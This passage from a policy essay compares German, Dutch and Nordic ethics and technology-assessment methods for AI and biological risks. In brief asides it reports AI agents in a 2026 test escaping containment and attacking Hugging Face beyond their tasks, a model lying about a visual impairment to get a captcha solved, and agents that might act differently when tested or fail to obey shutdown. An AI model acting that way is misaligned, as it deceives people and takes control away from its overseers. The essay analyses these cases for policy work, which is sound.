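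The Leopoldina says the joint committee will continue until 2030. In December 2025 the research ministry, the German states and the main research organisations agreed on a national platform for research security, according to the University of Jena's *Establishment of a national platform for research safety*. The platform is meant to protect research, collaborations and infrastructure, a much broader task than judging dangerous experiments.

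### What TAB studied in 2026

The Bundestag's defence committee proposed the study of AI and biological weapons. TAB examined three fears: that AI could help untrained people produce dangerous biological agents, that it could enable more harmful or entirely new agents, and that it could weaken the measures that protect against them. TAB's full report, *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundestag, 2026), covers evidence up to May 2026. The research committee accepted it on 8 July and discussed it in public with experts the same day.

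Most of the debate is about what an attacker can learn from large language models. Several models do better than human experts on written tests of relevant knowledge. But someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still fail when they try to do it, so TAB relied more on studies that compare people who use AI with people who have only ordinary internet tools.

Several larger studies found no statistically significant benefit from AI, but in a more recent one, students with little or no background in biology who used several models together sometimes matched or surpassed experts on written tasks. TAB could check few of the results because researchers often withheld their tasks and original data for security reasons.

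TAB's best evidence came from a first large study in real laboratories, described in its *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*. Students with little or no laboratory experience attempted basic tasks using mid-2025 language models, and did no better than students using conventional internet tools. TAB concluded that AI is currently unlikely to lower the barriers substantially for people with little or no expertise.

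A legislator could read that conclusion too broadly. The models were about a year old when the committee accepted the report, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The result is a useful baseline for later experiments but weak evidence of what current models can do. The study also tested beginners. A doctoral student in biology already has many of the skills they lacked and might gain more from AI. TAB leaves both questions open and expects researchers will have to repeat such experiments.

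TAB is similarly cautious about specialised AI models for biology. These models can redesign known toxins so that the usual checks on synthetic DNA orders might miss them, but many of the redesigned versions probably no longer work. TAB thought that AI models could not yet design entirely new pathogens. In August 2026, according to TAB's list of press coverage, the German medical journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* reported the first complete bacteriophages generated with AI. Bacteriophages infect bacteria, not people, so this does not refute TAB's judgement, but it shows that such judgements can quickly need revision.

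Past attacks by non-state groups caused few deaths. In the Bundestag report, TAB warns that this may not last, because a contagious agent could do enormous damage even if an attacker released very little of it. TAB calls the production of a pandemic virus by people with little expertise a possible "black swan", an event with very low probability and extreme effects, and thinks legislators should consider further precautions now.

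### TAB's options and the "if-then" strategy

TAB sets out four kinds of measure:

- **Check orders for synthetic DNA.** Germany could support the planned European Biotech Act, which would in effect oblige suppliers across the EU to screen both orders and customers.
- **Monitor and control the most capable AI models for biology.** Developers could restrict access to these models, or to the data needed to train them.
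- **Strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.** The treaty has 189 parties but no binding way to verify that they obey it. Voluntary visits by experts from other countries could be a start.
- **Prepare for an attack.** Germany could improve early detection and vaccine development, and work with AI companies to identify users who seem to be planning harm.

All of these would reduce the danger from human attackers with or without AI. Better detection and faster vaccines would also help against natural epidemics.

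TAB is most hesitant about controlling access to AI models, because controls could slow medical research and the development of countermeasures a country would need in a crisis. It also notes that strict controls could unfairly shut out researchers at small institutions or in poorer countries, and says any restrictions should therefore cover as little data as possible. TAB thus raises a typical concern of AI ethics, the distribution of power and opportunity, in a study of mass-casualty weapons. The report's summary gives less attention to privacy when it suggests monitoring suspicious conversations with chatbots.

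The "if-then" strategy comes from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. A panel of experts would keep reviewing the evidence and could set thresholds in advance. If the evidence crossed a threshold, the panel would reassess the risk and the government could tighten its rules. For example, the government might decide today that developers must restrict certain models if a laboratory study shows that they help beginners substantially more than an internet search does. The government could also relax its rules if a danger proved smaller than expected.

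This is a practical way to handle the evidence threshold in the precautionary principle, because politicians would argue about how much evidence is enough before they knew whose product the threshold would affect. But the strategy works only if somebody keeps running the experiments and the panel can see data that companies and researchers now withhold. The panel would also resemble the DURC commission proposed in 2014. If Germany had set up that commission, it might already have a body of experts to do the job.

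### Why no rival camp formed

The dispute over biosecurity in Germany was about who should control dangerous research. The research organisations wanted scientists to do it, while the council wanted a law as well. Both accepted that misuse could be catastrophic.

Some critics of genetic engineering treated the risk as serious rather than as a distraction. Potthof recalls in *Mehr Biosecurity!* that two such groups, the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk and Testbiotech, wrote to Chancellor Angela Merkel in March 2012 to ask why the government was ignoring "superviruses". Potthof later welcomed the council's proposals and urged politicians and scientists to act on them quickly. For these critics, a possible pandemic was one more reason to supervise an industry they already distrusted. Critics of AI companies could see loss of control over AI in the same way.

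The commission's small workload may also have mattered. A commission for ten projects a year takes almost no money or attention from other causes, so nobody had to compete with it for either.

### What loss of control over AI lacks

The clearest difference between the two risks is that everyone knows how an epidemic kills, so the council could recommend precautions without knowing how likely an attack was. The Karlsruhe reviewers also had no usable probability for existential risk from AI, but they concluded that policymakers should turn their attention elsewhere. A few months later, TAB, which their institute runs, advised considering precautions against a biological "black swan". The lack of a probability therefore cannot explain the different treatment. The advisers were much more confident that a pandemic virus could kill millions than that an AI system could. That difference in confidence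 is reasonable, though the break-in at Hugging Face has made it smaller.

A biological attack also has human culprits. DURC is defined as research that *others* could misuse, which fits both criminal law and the council's view that only people can act. An AI system that escapes control may have no malicious person behind it. An ethics committee that used the usual definition of DURC would have little to say about an experiment with autonomous agents unless someone might steal or abuse the results.

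In 2014, however, the council also discussed laboratory accidents, in which a virus escapes without anyone intending it. A virus needs containment even though it has no intentions. Biosafety, which covers such accidents, is therefore a better model for loss of control over AI than biosecurity, which covers deliberate misuse. The comparison has limits, since the four laboratory safety levels apply to organisms with largely known properties, and an AI system, unlike a virus, could read its instructions or search for weaknesses in the software used to contain it.

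The council already had suitable criteria from 2014. It wrote then that, when the possible consequences are limited in scope, the safer of two options is the one whose effects people can better predict, contain and reverse. It added that technology or research that nobody can control by technical means is not morally sound. Applied to AI, these criteria raise the question of whether developers can contain an advanced system and switch it off. In its opinion on AI, the council set superintelligence aside without asking this question.

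The two requests help explain why. In 2012 there was a specific experiment to discuss, and the government asked whether the rules for such research were good enough. Wolfgang Schäuble's 2020 request was about the relationship between humans and machines. If the council had been asked whether German rules could contain an AI system that resists shutdown, it would have had to examine that danger, whatever it thought about machine minds.

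On biological weapons, both bodies could also build on existing treaties, lists of dangerous organisms and public institutions such as the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. These made the subject a recognised matter of defence. No comparable treaty forbids building AI that its developers cannot control. But having a treaty matters less than it might seem, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and Germany never adopted the law that its ethics council thought necessary.

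Finally, regulators could identify a small number of projects and check them at a physical step, the production of DNA. The same is partly true of loss of control, because few organisations can train the most capable AI models, and the AI Act already singles out those models by the computing power used in training. A later checkpoint is harder to find, because a company can give an agent access to thousands of other systems without ordering anything from a supplier who might refuse.

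## Dutch methods: designing for values and studying disruptive technologies

Dutch philosophers of technology have concentrated on the design stage, when engineers are still deciding what a product will do, whereas screening DNA orders catches an attacker only after the design work. Their best-known method, value sensitive design (VSD), identifies the values of the people a technology affects and turns them into requirements that engineers can build to and test.

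### From Seattle to Delft

VSD is American in origin. Batya Friedman of the University of Washington introduced it in 1996, according to *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019). Engineers already designed for speed and ease of use, and Friedman wanted them to treat values such as privacy in the same way. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, describe three kinds of investigation, which designers may carry out in any order and repeat:

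- **Conceptual:** whose values should the product support, what do those values mean here, and what happens when they conflict?
- **Empirical:** what do the people concerned actually value? This includes people who never touch the product, such as a patient whose doctor uses it.
- **Technical:** how do existing products help or harm these values, and what could engineers build instead?

Friedman and colleagues listed thirteen values for information systems, from privacy and freedom from bias to courtesy and calmness. Others would rather ask the people affected which values matter to them. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend doing both for AI, because a list can leave out what matters in a particular place, and a group of users may fail to mention something important.

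At Delft University of Technology, Jeroen van den Hoven brought VSD and related methods together under the name "Design for Values". He likes to cite how the Dutch Senate blocked compulsory smart energy meters in 2009 and a national electronic patient record in 2011, in both cases largely over privacy concerns that the designers could have dealt with years earlier. His Delft colleague Ibo van de Poel added a values hierarchy in 2013. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) explains that designers using it first specify an abstract value as norms, and then each norm as technical or organisational requirements. The same value can lead to different requirements in a hospital and a bank.

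### From a value to a test

Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax department that trains a neural network to pick out returns for closer inspection. They published the example in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government had resigned because tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. With invented figures, the hierarchy might look like this:

1. **Value:** freedom from bias.
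2. **Norm:** honest taxpayers should run the same risk of an investigation wherever they were born.
3. **Requirement:** the share of honest returns that the software flags may differ by at most one percentage point between people born abroad and people born in the Netherlands.
4. **Test:** officials inspect a random sample of returns in full, so that they know which ones are honest, and then run the software on them.

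Suppose the sample contains 4,000 honest returns from people born abroad and 16,000 from people born in the Netherlands. The software flags 280 (7%) of the first group and 640 (4%) of the second. This difference of three percentage points is far more than chance would explain, so the software fails. Deleting the taxpayer's birthplace from the data may not help, since Umbrello and van de Poel warn that postcodes can reveal much the same information.

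Critics can use the hierarchy to see exactly where they disagree. Someone might accept the value but prefer another norm, that a flag should be equally reliable for both groups. The tax office usually can't satisfy both norms. Suppose 5% of returns in one group are fraudulent and 2% in the other, and the software flags 80% of fraudulent returns and 4% of honest ones in each group. About 51% of its flags are then correct in the first group but only 29% in the second. Testing can't determine which norm is right, so somebody has to make a political choice.

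Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, question how value sensitive design moves "top-down" from intended values to specifications at the start of a project. A team can also read Van de Poel's hierarchy upwards, from a requirement to the value it serves, which helps when it discovers halfway through a project that its software embodies a value nobody chose.

### Systems that learn after release

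A neural network can acquire a bias that its designers did not intend or foresee, even if they removed ethnicity and postcodes from its data. It may behave as if it followed a discriminatory rule, and inspectors may not be able to detect this by examining the network. Umbrello and van de Poel say that a learning system can in this way "disembody" the values its designers put into it.

They propose three changes to VSD. Designers should add AI-specific principles as norms. They should distinguish values that a system must respect, which become fixed limits, from those it should promote as far as possible. They should also continue the process after release, watching for unwanted effects and redesigning the system when they find them.

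Umbrello and van de Poel also recommend trials of increasing size, much as researchers test a new drug. Their example is Covid apps. Engineers could protect privacy by storing data on the phone, but an app might also make people feel safe and so keep less distance from each other, which the designers could discover only by watching people use it.

Other Dutch researchers are working on ways to check the values in AI systems. Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen, in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, look for tools to validate that public-sector AI has the values it should. Engineers Online's *TNO ontwikkelt meetinstrument om verantwoord gedrag van AI te controleren* (2026) reports that TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, is developing an instrument to measure how far AI systems keep to values set in advance.

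A system that loses its designers' values as it learns is close to what AI safety researchers fear. The remedy depends on operators noticing the change and being able to withdraw the system. A tax office can go back to last year's software, but an agent that had copied itself to other people's computers would be harder to withdraw.

### Verbeek and guidance ethics

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who developed his theory at the University of Twente, is less confident that the values designers put into a product will stay there. He argues that technology mediates between people and the world, helping to shape what they perceive and how they act. His standard example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. It presents the fetus as a patient whom doctors can examine, and if they find an abnormality, the parents have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, a decision earlier generations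 did not face.

If technology changes people's values, ethicists cannot act as border guards who check each new product against a fixed set of values. Verbeek wants them to accompany it into society instead. With ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society, he turned this into a workshop on one concrete technology in one setting. ECP (2020) describes the aim as guiding a technology rather than judging it. Verbeek and Tijink (2019), in *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek*, give the workshop three phases:

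1. **Case:** participants establish what the technology does and where people will use it.
2. **Dialogue:** they work out who is involved, what effects to expect and which values are at stake.
3. **Options for action:** they look for ways to change the technology, its surroundings or the way people use it.

One of their cases is AI in psychiatric care. A clinic might want software to predict which patients will become violent. Nurses might point out that staff who see a high score will treat the patient warily and so provoke the aggression they expect. The group could ask the developer to show the reasons for a score, the clinic could forbid isolating anyone because of their score, and staff could practise questioning the scores. ECP trains the workshops' moderators, who meet regularly to compare experiences, according to its *Handleiding workshop ethiek en digitalisering* (2022).

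This method is practical for everyday harms because participants can carry out most of what they propose. But it begins with a technology that somebody already intends to use, so participants in a workshop at the clinic are unlikely to ask whether a company should have trained the underlying model at all. Verbeek's objection to border guards is convincing for products that people can keep adjusting, but much less so for a release that nobody can undo, where a check beforehand may be the only useful one.

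### New technology as a social experiment

Van de Poel is more willing to stop a technology. He argues that nobody can reliably predict how a new technology will change society, so its introduction is an experiment on society and should meet conditions similar to those for medical experiments on people. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he derived sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics:

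- **Avoiding harm:** there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. Those responsible monitor and contain the risks, scale up gradually, avoid lock-in, protect society's resilience, and are able and willing to stop.
- **Doing good:** people can reasonably expect social benefits, and it is clear who is responsible for what.
- **Respecting autonomy:** those affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body has approved it.
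- **Justice:** vulnerable people have extra protection, hazards and benefits are fairly distributed, and harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation.

The conditions apply equally to present AI harms and catastrophic risks. Taxpayers cannot withdraw from the tax department's use of its software, so that use is hard to justify if they also do not know about it. OpenAI's cybersecurity test of July 2026 violated several of the conditions because the company failed to contain its agents and exposed Hugging Face to an experiment it had not agreed to join.

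Human extinction could not be reversed or compensated for, so a strict reading of the last condition forbids any experiment with a realistic chance of causing it. As with the precautionary principle, someone still has to decide when a chance is realistic. The containment condition is weaker. It requires containment only as far as reasonably possible, so a company could argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution and go ahead.

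### Concepts that stop working

Since 2020, researchers at several Dutch universities have worked together in Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, a ten-year publicly funded programme. One of them is Hopster, who proposed the evidence threshold for precaution. In 2023, Van de Poel, Hopster and six colleagues edited an introduction to the programme's work.

Their most distinctive idea is *conceptual disruption*, which occurs when a technology makes people unsure how to apply a basic concept. This can happen because no existing concept fits the new situation, or because two concepts fit but have conflicting implications. The classic case is the mechanical ventilator, which could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had permanently stopped, so doctors no longer knew whether such a patient was dead. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed a new criterion, which became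 known as brain death.

AI makes concepts such as action, responsibility and control harder to apply. The German Ethics Council responded by keeping its concept of action narrow, so that only people can act. A researcher studying conceptual disruption would also ask what that choice obscures, such as harm without a human culprit.

The idea of conceptual disruption is useful for finding such blind spots, but not for judging how dangerous they are. People may be deeply confused about whether a chatbot can be a friend without anyone dying as a result, and some deadly events, such as power cuts, involve no conceptual confusion.

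### Do value sensitive design and AI alignment share a problem?

Van den Hoven and Filippo Santoni de Sio set out two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018, mainly with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not meet the first condition, since they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks and continued anyway.

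In a 2023 chapter on AI and unintended consequences, van de Poel argued against giving AI systems the capacity for moral reasoning, because this could reduce human control. He preferred to set values for how the systems may evolve and to experiment with them responsibly. In 2022, Sven Nyholm, another editor of the programme's introduction, discussed Nick Bostrom's and Stuart Russell's warnings about losing control of AI. He mainly argued that complete control is not always good, and that wanting it over a robot made to resemble a person is morally troubling. Umbrello had already contributed a chapter on VSD to a 2018 book on AI safety.

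There is a good case that value sensitive design (VSD) and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, address the same problem. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) connect fairer algorithms and AI safety through a single question: how to align AI with human values and keep it under human control. They note that most technical work deals with one person and one agent, whereas a society also has to decide whose values count. Designers using VSD have asked that question since the 1990s.

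Recent alignment research has moved in the same direction. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, concludes that alignment has to be a continuing process because values compete, change and depend heavily on context. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) describes a workshop where AI users identified values at risk, such as research integrity, and considered both tools for correcting the system as they worked, such as sliders, and not using the system at all.

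*Position* (2024) divides alignment into two challenges, specifying values carefully and making sure the system adopts them robustly. VSD mostly addresses the first. The value of human control illustrates the difference. One norm based on it is that operators can always stop an agent, and a requirement might be that the agent and all its copies halt within five seconds of a command. Testers might give the command 1,000 times and see the agent obey every time.

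The test is worth doing, but the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, if customers tell agents to stop 100,000 times a day, agents would disobey about 300 times. Agents may also behave differently in tests and in use because, unlike a tax office's software under audit, a capable agent might notice that it is being tested.

The objection that value sensitive design (VSD) assumes a controllable product is largely right. Designers who use it expect to inspect a prototype, correct it and try again, while safety researchers worry about a system that would interfere with that process. VSD can still help these researchers state what control means, who should have it and which test result would count as a failure.

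A second, less serious objection is that VSD requires designers to identify and consult stakeholders, while a global catastrophe would affect everyone, including people not yet born. Behnam Taebi and others at Delft have studied nuclear waste, whose risks last thousands of years, by asking what the present generation owes to later ones. Designers can't interview future people, but they can safely assume that those people would want to live and to be able to correct mistakes.

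### The Rathenau Instituut on generative AI

The Rathenau Instituut also organises its work on AI around values. It defines public values as what a society considers important and thinks it must protect systematically. In 2023 it studied generative AI at the request of the Dutch interior ministry. The English version of its report, *Generative AI* (2024), groups the risks under safety, human-centredness and justice, and also discusses democracy.

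The chapter on safety begins with leaked personal data and discrimination, then covers false medical advice, help with making bombs or dangerous chemicals, and systems whose behaviour their developers cannot predict. The researchers mention a model that pretended to have a visual impairment to persuade a person to solve a test meant to keep out robots. They say such cases explain why some people fear that the long-term danger is existential.

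The institute attributes these problems partly to a shared cause: the models are too complex for anyone to understand fully. It also uses "alignment" both for training a model not to give racist answers and for the problem of a highly autonomous system pursuing goals its developers never intended. It therefore analyzes present harms and catastrophic risk together, though briefly, which the German Ethics Council's opinion of the same year does not do.

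In a box on general AI, the institute reports that some experts warn of a threat to humanity, while others call this speculative and a distraction from present harms. It adds that the models are already affecting society, whatever they may become. Unlike OPECST's report, the box gives legislators no judgment of how serious the existential danger is.

The Rathenau Instituut recommends five courses of action. The government should:

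- make it possible to take harmful applications off the market
- ensure that laws can cope with future developments
- invest in international AI policy
- set an ambitious agenda for responsible generative AI
- encourage public debate about whether the technology is desirable.

The power to withdraw an application would help against both a biased recruitment tool and a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon. In its summary, the institute justifies stronger policy by citing discrimination, security, disinformation, competition and the exploitation of workers. "Security" could include a catastrophe, but the summary does not mention loss of control as a reason.

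The institute deals better with how to specify values. It asks when the risk of discrimination under the EU's AI Act has become acceptably low, and for whom. The tax department must answer this question before it can choose a limit of one percentage point.

### Later work, and a question about AI agents

Since then the institute has mostly studied how AI changes particular parts of society. *Signals for the Future* (Wals, Karstens and colleagues, 2025) responds to the Dutch intelligence service, which asked the institute how to protect a country where, ten years from now, people might communicate mainly through powerful companies' platforms or turn away from new technology. The institute is also holding citizen dialogues until 2027, and *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* (van Trigt, 2026) reports much unease among participants.

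In another project, on generative AI in science, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) uses backcasting, which means describing a desirable future and reasoning back to what people must do to reach it. Monterie (2026), in *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap*, reports that in November 2026 the institute found Dutch experts deeply divided over what role the technology should have in science, and that it called for quick decisions. Backcasting suits a debate about goals but is less suited to disasters, since people who start from the future they want may never look at what could prevent that future.

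*Naar een beter digitaal Nederland*, the Rathenau Instituut's early 2026 advice to the new government on digital policy, recommends tempering hype and watching concrete applications. It describes a creeping long-term risk that society will lose its say over digital life to American technology companies, rather than to AI systems. It also calls for stricter rules for chatbots that simulate human relationships, which it treats as a matter of human dignity.

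The institute's chapter on new technology considers large dangers from machines nobody has built yet. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects messages on the internet, and the researchers warn of enormous disruption. They cite the national audit office's finding that 71% of central government organisations had not started to introduce new security standards. In this case, though, experts know how the harm would occur and what would prevent it. The chapter covers quantum technology and neurotechnology because the institute had already studied them.

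The institute does not appear to have published a study devoted to AI agents or loss of control, although its board sets its programme and could commission one. In April 2026, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government acknowledged that far-reaching autonomy in AI models might create systemic risks. The security services had judged in December 2024 that AI had only a very small chance of gaining control over people and affecting national security.

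After the attack on Hugging Face, a senator asked whether that judgement still held. Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, also asked whether Dutch security law can deal with a threat that comes from an AI system's own behaviour, without a hostile person or state behind it. This question is a good example of conceptual disruption, and a parliament could ask its technology assessment office to study it.

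## Nordic methods: citizen panels, technology boards and a futures committee

In a Dutch guidance ethics workshop, people discuss a technology that somebody already plans to use. Denmark's consensus conferences give citizens a larger role. A small panel of ordinary people decides which questions about a technology matter, puts them to experts in public and writes the advice to politicians itself.

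### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology, then a public advisory body, developed the method and held more than 20 conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation. *The Danish Consensus Conference* and Involve's *Consensus conference* describe how it works:

1. **Selection.** The organisers draw 12 to 16 lay people by lot.
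2. **Preparation.** The panel receives a detailed information pack and meets for two weekends to study the subject.
3. **Questions.** The panel decides what the main points of the debate are and chooses the witnesses.
4. **Public conference.** Experts, interest groups and policymakers answer the panel's questions in front of an audience.
5. **Report.** The panel writes a consensus document for politicians and the public. Its members do not settle differences by majority vote or by bargaining.

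A 1987 conference covered gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme, though the panel may not have been the reason.

The questioning can be hard on experts. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, studied a 2003 conference on environmental economics, where economists had to justify assumptions they normally share without discussion. They did badly, which Blok attributes to their failure to reflect on their own values. A panel on advanced AI could question both sides this way, whereas the Karlsruhe heuristic tests only the warnings. The panel could ask a safety researcher why she expects developers to lose control, ask a sceptic why he doesn't, and ask both who pays them.

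People drawn by lot are also unlikely to belong to either camp, and they have to cover present harms and catastrophic risks in one document. But a panel of 14 is too small to represent minorities reliably, which is a serious weakness on a subject such as discrimination. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, the panel has a 49% chance of including none of its members (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49).

### How Denmark gave up its technology board

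Denmark set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986, and parliament gave it its own act in 1995. The government moved to dissolve it in 2011, and the act lapsed in 2012, according to EPTA's *Denmark*. The board continued as a private foundation, of a Danish type that is funded by commercial income and spends it on the common good, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. In 2023 it merged with another participation organisation, which brought its staff to 65, according to the board's *Merger of organisations*. It has been called Democracy X since 2024.

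The foundation is doing well, with about as many staff as the Rathenau Instituut. But Denmark lost an office that could study a subject simply because the country might need to know about it. The foundation needs customers, and although municipalities will pay for help with their energy plans, it's hard to think of anyone who would pay for a citizen panel of 14 Danes on loss of control over AI.

The Danish case is not unique, since the American OTA had already closed in 1995. A parliament that creates an office by law can abolish it by law, even if the office's methods are well known abroad. This is a particular problem for catastrophic risk, because somebody has to keep checking the evidence through several changes of government. The "if-then" strategy that TAB describes for biological weapons would be of little use if its expert panel disappeared after one election.

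### The Danish Data Ethics Council

Denmark, like France, divides ethical advice among several bodies. The Nationalt Center for Etik's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) lists four that the center supports, including the Council on Ethics and the Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd), which advises only on new digital technologies.

Dataetisk Råd's main report on AI, *Generativ AI og offentlige myndigheder* (2025), is about the mistakes generative AI makes when public authorities use it. The council distinguishes six uses, from collecting ideas to assessing the facts of a case, because a mistake that is harmless in one may seriously harm a citizen in another. The council also used AI to proofread the report and found 19 errors in the suggested corrections.

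The council asks how high the risk of error must be before an authority should do without the system, and how sure the authority must be that it has measured that risk correctly. These resemble the precautionary principle's questions about evidence, applied to an office letter instead of a disaster. The council's eight recommendations include starting with low-risk uses, checking riskier systems more thoroughly and giving staff enough resources to do the checking.

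Dataetisk Råd groups the wider challenges of generative AI into use, misuse and broader effects, with examples such as bias, deepfakes and environmental damage. Its other recent work deals with AI in health and welfare and with a bill on the police intelligence service. The government introduced the bill without a data ethics assessment, so the council wrote one (*Dataetisk konsekvensvurdering af lovforslag om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)*, 2025) and found serious problems. None of these projects set out to examine catastrophic risk, so they fail the same-body test.

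Dataetisk Råd makes one recommendation that could still serve both concerns, a national public register of every generative AI system that authorities use. The register would list each system's purpose, technical specifications and role in the office's work. The council justifies it by the need for an overview, shared experience and responsible use. If a widely used model failed or proved dangerous, the government could also use the register to see which services depended on it. The council would only have to add that reason for its proposal to pass the same-remedies test.

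### The Norwegian Board of Technology

Norway kept its public technology board, the Norwegian Board of Technology, which writes a yearly trend report for parliament. *Tech trends for the Storting 2026* (2026) covers five subjects. One chapter is about autonomous drones, in a war where drones now cause most front-line casualties. Another is about chatbots that people, many of them young, treat as friends, therapists or partners. Neither chapter is about AI that escapes control.

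The Norwegian Board of Technology also led the European offices' joint work on AI and democracy in 2024. According to its *Årsrapporten til Teknologirådet for 2024*, representatives of 27 parliaments discussed the subject in Oslo that October, drawing on an international report about elections, public services and national sovereignty.

The board's director, Tore Tennøe, has come closer to connecting the two concerns. His slides, *Generativ kunstig intelligens og offentlig sektor*, list reasons for caution about AI in government: systems invent facts, can be unpredictable, can have goals and values other than ours, and discriminate, and nobody fully understands how they work. The Rathenau Instituut similarly traced several kinds of harm to models too complex to understand. Tennøe's slides only list the reasons, so they hint at a common analysis but don't yet provide one.

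### Two citizen consultations on AI

The Norwegian Board of Technology invited 26 randomly selected people to a workshop on AI in public services, described in its *Citizen workshop*. Its staff had written three stories about imaginary future services: a digital companion for pregnant women, a personal AI psychologist, and software that predicts which young people will need help. Participants discussed the stories in five groups, each with a moderator from the board, and filled in a survey.

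They were positive about AI on the whole and gave the authorities eight pieces of advice:

- protect data and privacy
- let AI supplement professionals, but not always replace them
- use it to make services simpler
- spend the resources it frees on better services
- start where the consequences are small
- be careful with predictions about people
- give everyone equal access
- share solutions between municipalities.

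Most of this would suit the Danish Data Ethics Council. The drawback of the last item is that if every municipality uses the same system, a single fault can stop them all on the same day. The three stories gave participants little reason to consider this.

Finland tried a much larger consultation in September 2025, when Sitra, a public fund that works on Finland's future, and the software company Reaktor ran an online discussion. They invited 10,000 randomly chosen Finns, according to Sitra's *Finns expect the use of AI in public services to be transparent*. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. Sitra's *Summary* reports that 6,429 people took part and wrote 169 of the 194 statements. The software identified a cautious group, about 59% of participants, and a group that wanted wider use of AI, about 14%. Both groups supported EU-level regulation and Finnish or European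 AI. Sitra and Reaktor turned the results into a rulebook for training the language models used in public services.

Participants chose whether to join, so these percentages do not show what Finns in general think. The agreement between the two groups is more interesting because it suggests which rules both would accept.

In both countries, the organisers had chosen public services as the subject before the citizens took part. The Danish method would give catastrophic risk a better chance of coming up because the panel defines the questions, although someone still has to choose the subject of the conference.

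### Finland's Committee for the Future

The Finnish Parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, made up of 17 members of parliament. They respond to the government's reports on the long-term future, deal directly with the prime minister and choose their own subjects, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*. The committee also assesses technology for parliament. Its *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022), published eight months before ChatGPT was released, includes a written conversation that members had with GPT-3 in a committee meeting.

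More recently the committee has published long technology forecasts. Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026), in *Societal transformations 2026*, used generative AI to judge how 100 emerging technologies might change 20 areas of society, from transport to power structures. The appendices run to more than 2,000 pages and are meant mainly for AI systems to read. A legislator would consult them through a chatbot, and Björkroth and colleagues warn that the quality of the answers depends on the model. The forecast ranks technologies by how much they will change the way society creates value, so it is a poor guide to which of them could do the most damage.

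The Committee for the Future gives its own opinion in *Framtidsredogörelse, del 1 Strategisk omvärldsanalys och scenarier för 2045* (2026), its reply to a government report with four scenarios for 2045. The committee chose seven themes for further hearings, including the threats and opportunities of AI. Experts told it about deepfakes, chatbots that change voters' minds, and who is liable for an AI agent's decision. They also reported that early-career employment in the United States had fallen by 16% in occupations where AI is widely usable, but that there was no such effect yet in Finland.

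One expert described a possible AI economy in 2035 in which public services and companies depend on long chains of suppliers. A fault, an update or a business decision at one large supplier affects dozens or hundreds of processes at once. The more closely AI controls physical machinery, the more directly such faults cause physical damage. The expert also imagined AI that develops itself, with agents that write and test software partly without direct human control while other systems attack them. The expert's main uncertainty was whether the transition would be orderly or leave some people and countries permanently behind.

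The committee partly passes the same-body test. It gives a reasoned account of how AI could contribute to a society-wide failure, but not of AI escaping human control, which appears only in the expert's scenario, with no judgement of how likely or deadly it would be.

The supplier chains are the best material for the same-analysis test because the committee's idea of resilience, like the German Ethics Council's advice on infrastructure, covers both dependence on a few companies and vulnerability in a crisis. The committee wants the government to improve preparedness for the challenges of AI and, more generally, for uncertainty and constant multiple crises. This remedy is weaker than the analysis, since almost any measure would satisfy it. An expert made the more concrete suggestion of using Finland's strength in 6G networks to run AI closer to the devices that need it. This would reduce dependence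 on central cloud services and make failures less widespread, but the committee reports the idea without recommending it.

The committee treated ecological disasters differently. It asked what everyday life in Finland would be like if the Atlantic current that warms northern Europe slowed or stopped, or if the sea suddenly rose by one or two metres. Although the scenarios had no probabilities, experts on food and health worked through the effects on crops, drinking water, vaccines and hospitals. The committee also wrote that anyone who waits for scientific proof of an ecological tipping point will act too late.

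The same exercise would be easy to set up for AI. The committee could ask which Finnish services would stop if operators had to switch off a widely used model for a month, or if they tried to switch it off and failed. It wouldn't first need to agree on how likely either scenario is, although it does want the government to estimate the likelihood of its scenarios more systematically.

The large dangers received less attention as the report moved from the expert to the committee and then to the plenary debate. The expert spoke of self-developing systems, while the committee wrote of risks to social peace in its conclusions. When the chair, Anna Kontula, presented the report in May 2026, she warned that AI could increase inequality, unsettle the labour market and allow hostile influence, according to the Parliament of Finland's minutes of the debate (2026). The prime minister did not mention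 AI in reply.

### Hansson on exposing other people to risk

The Norwegian citizens advised starting where the consequences are small, but did not say who should bear them. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, treats this question as central to the ethics of risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he objects to adding up the benefits and risks of an activity regardless of who gets which, because that method lets a decision-maker endanger one person whenever others will gain slightly more. An absolute right not to be endangered would not work either, since nobody could then drive a car.

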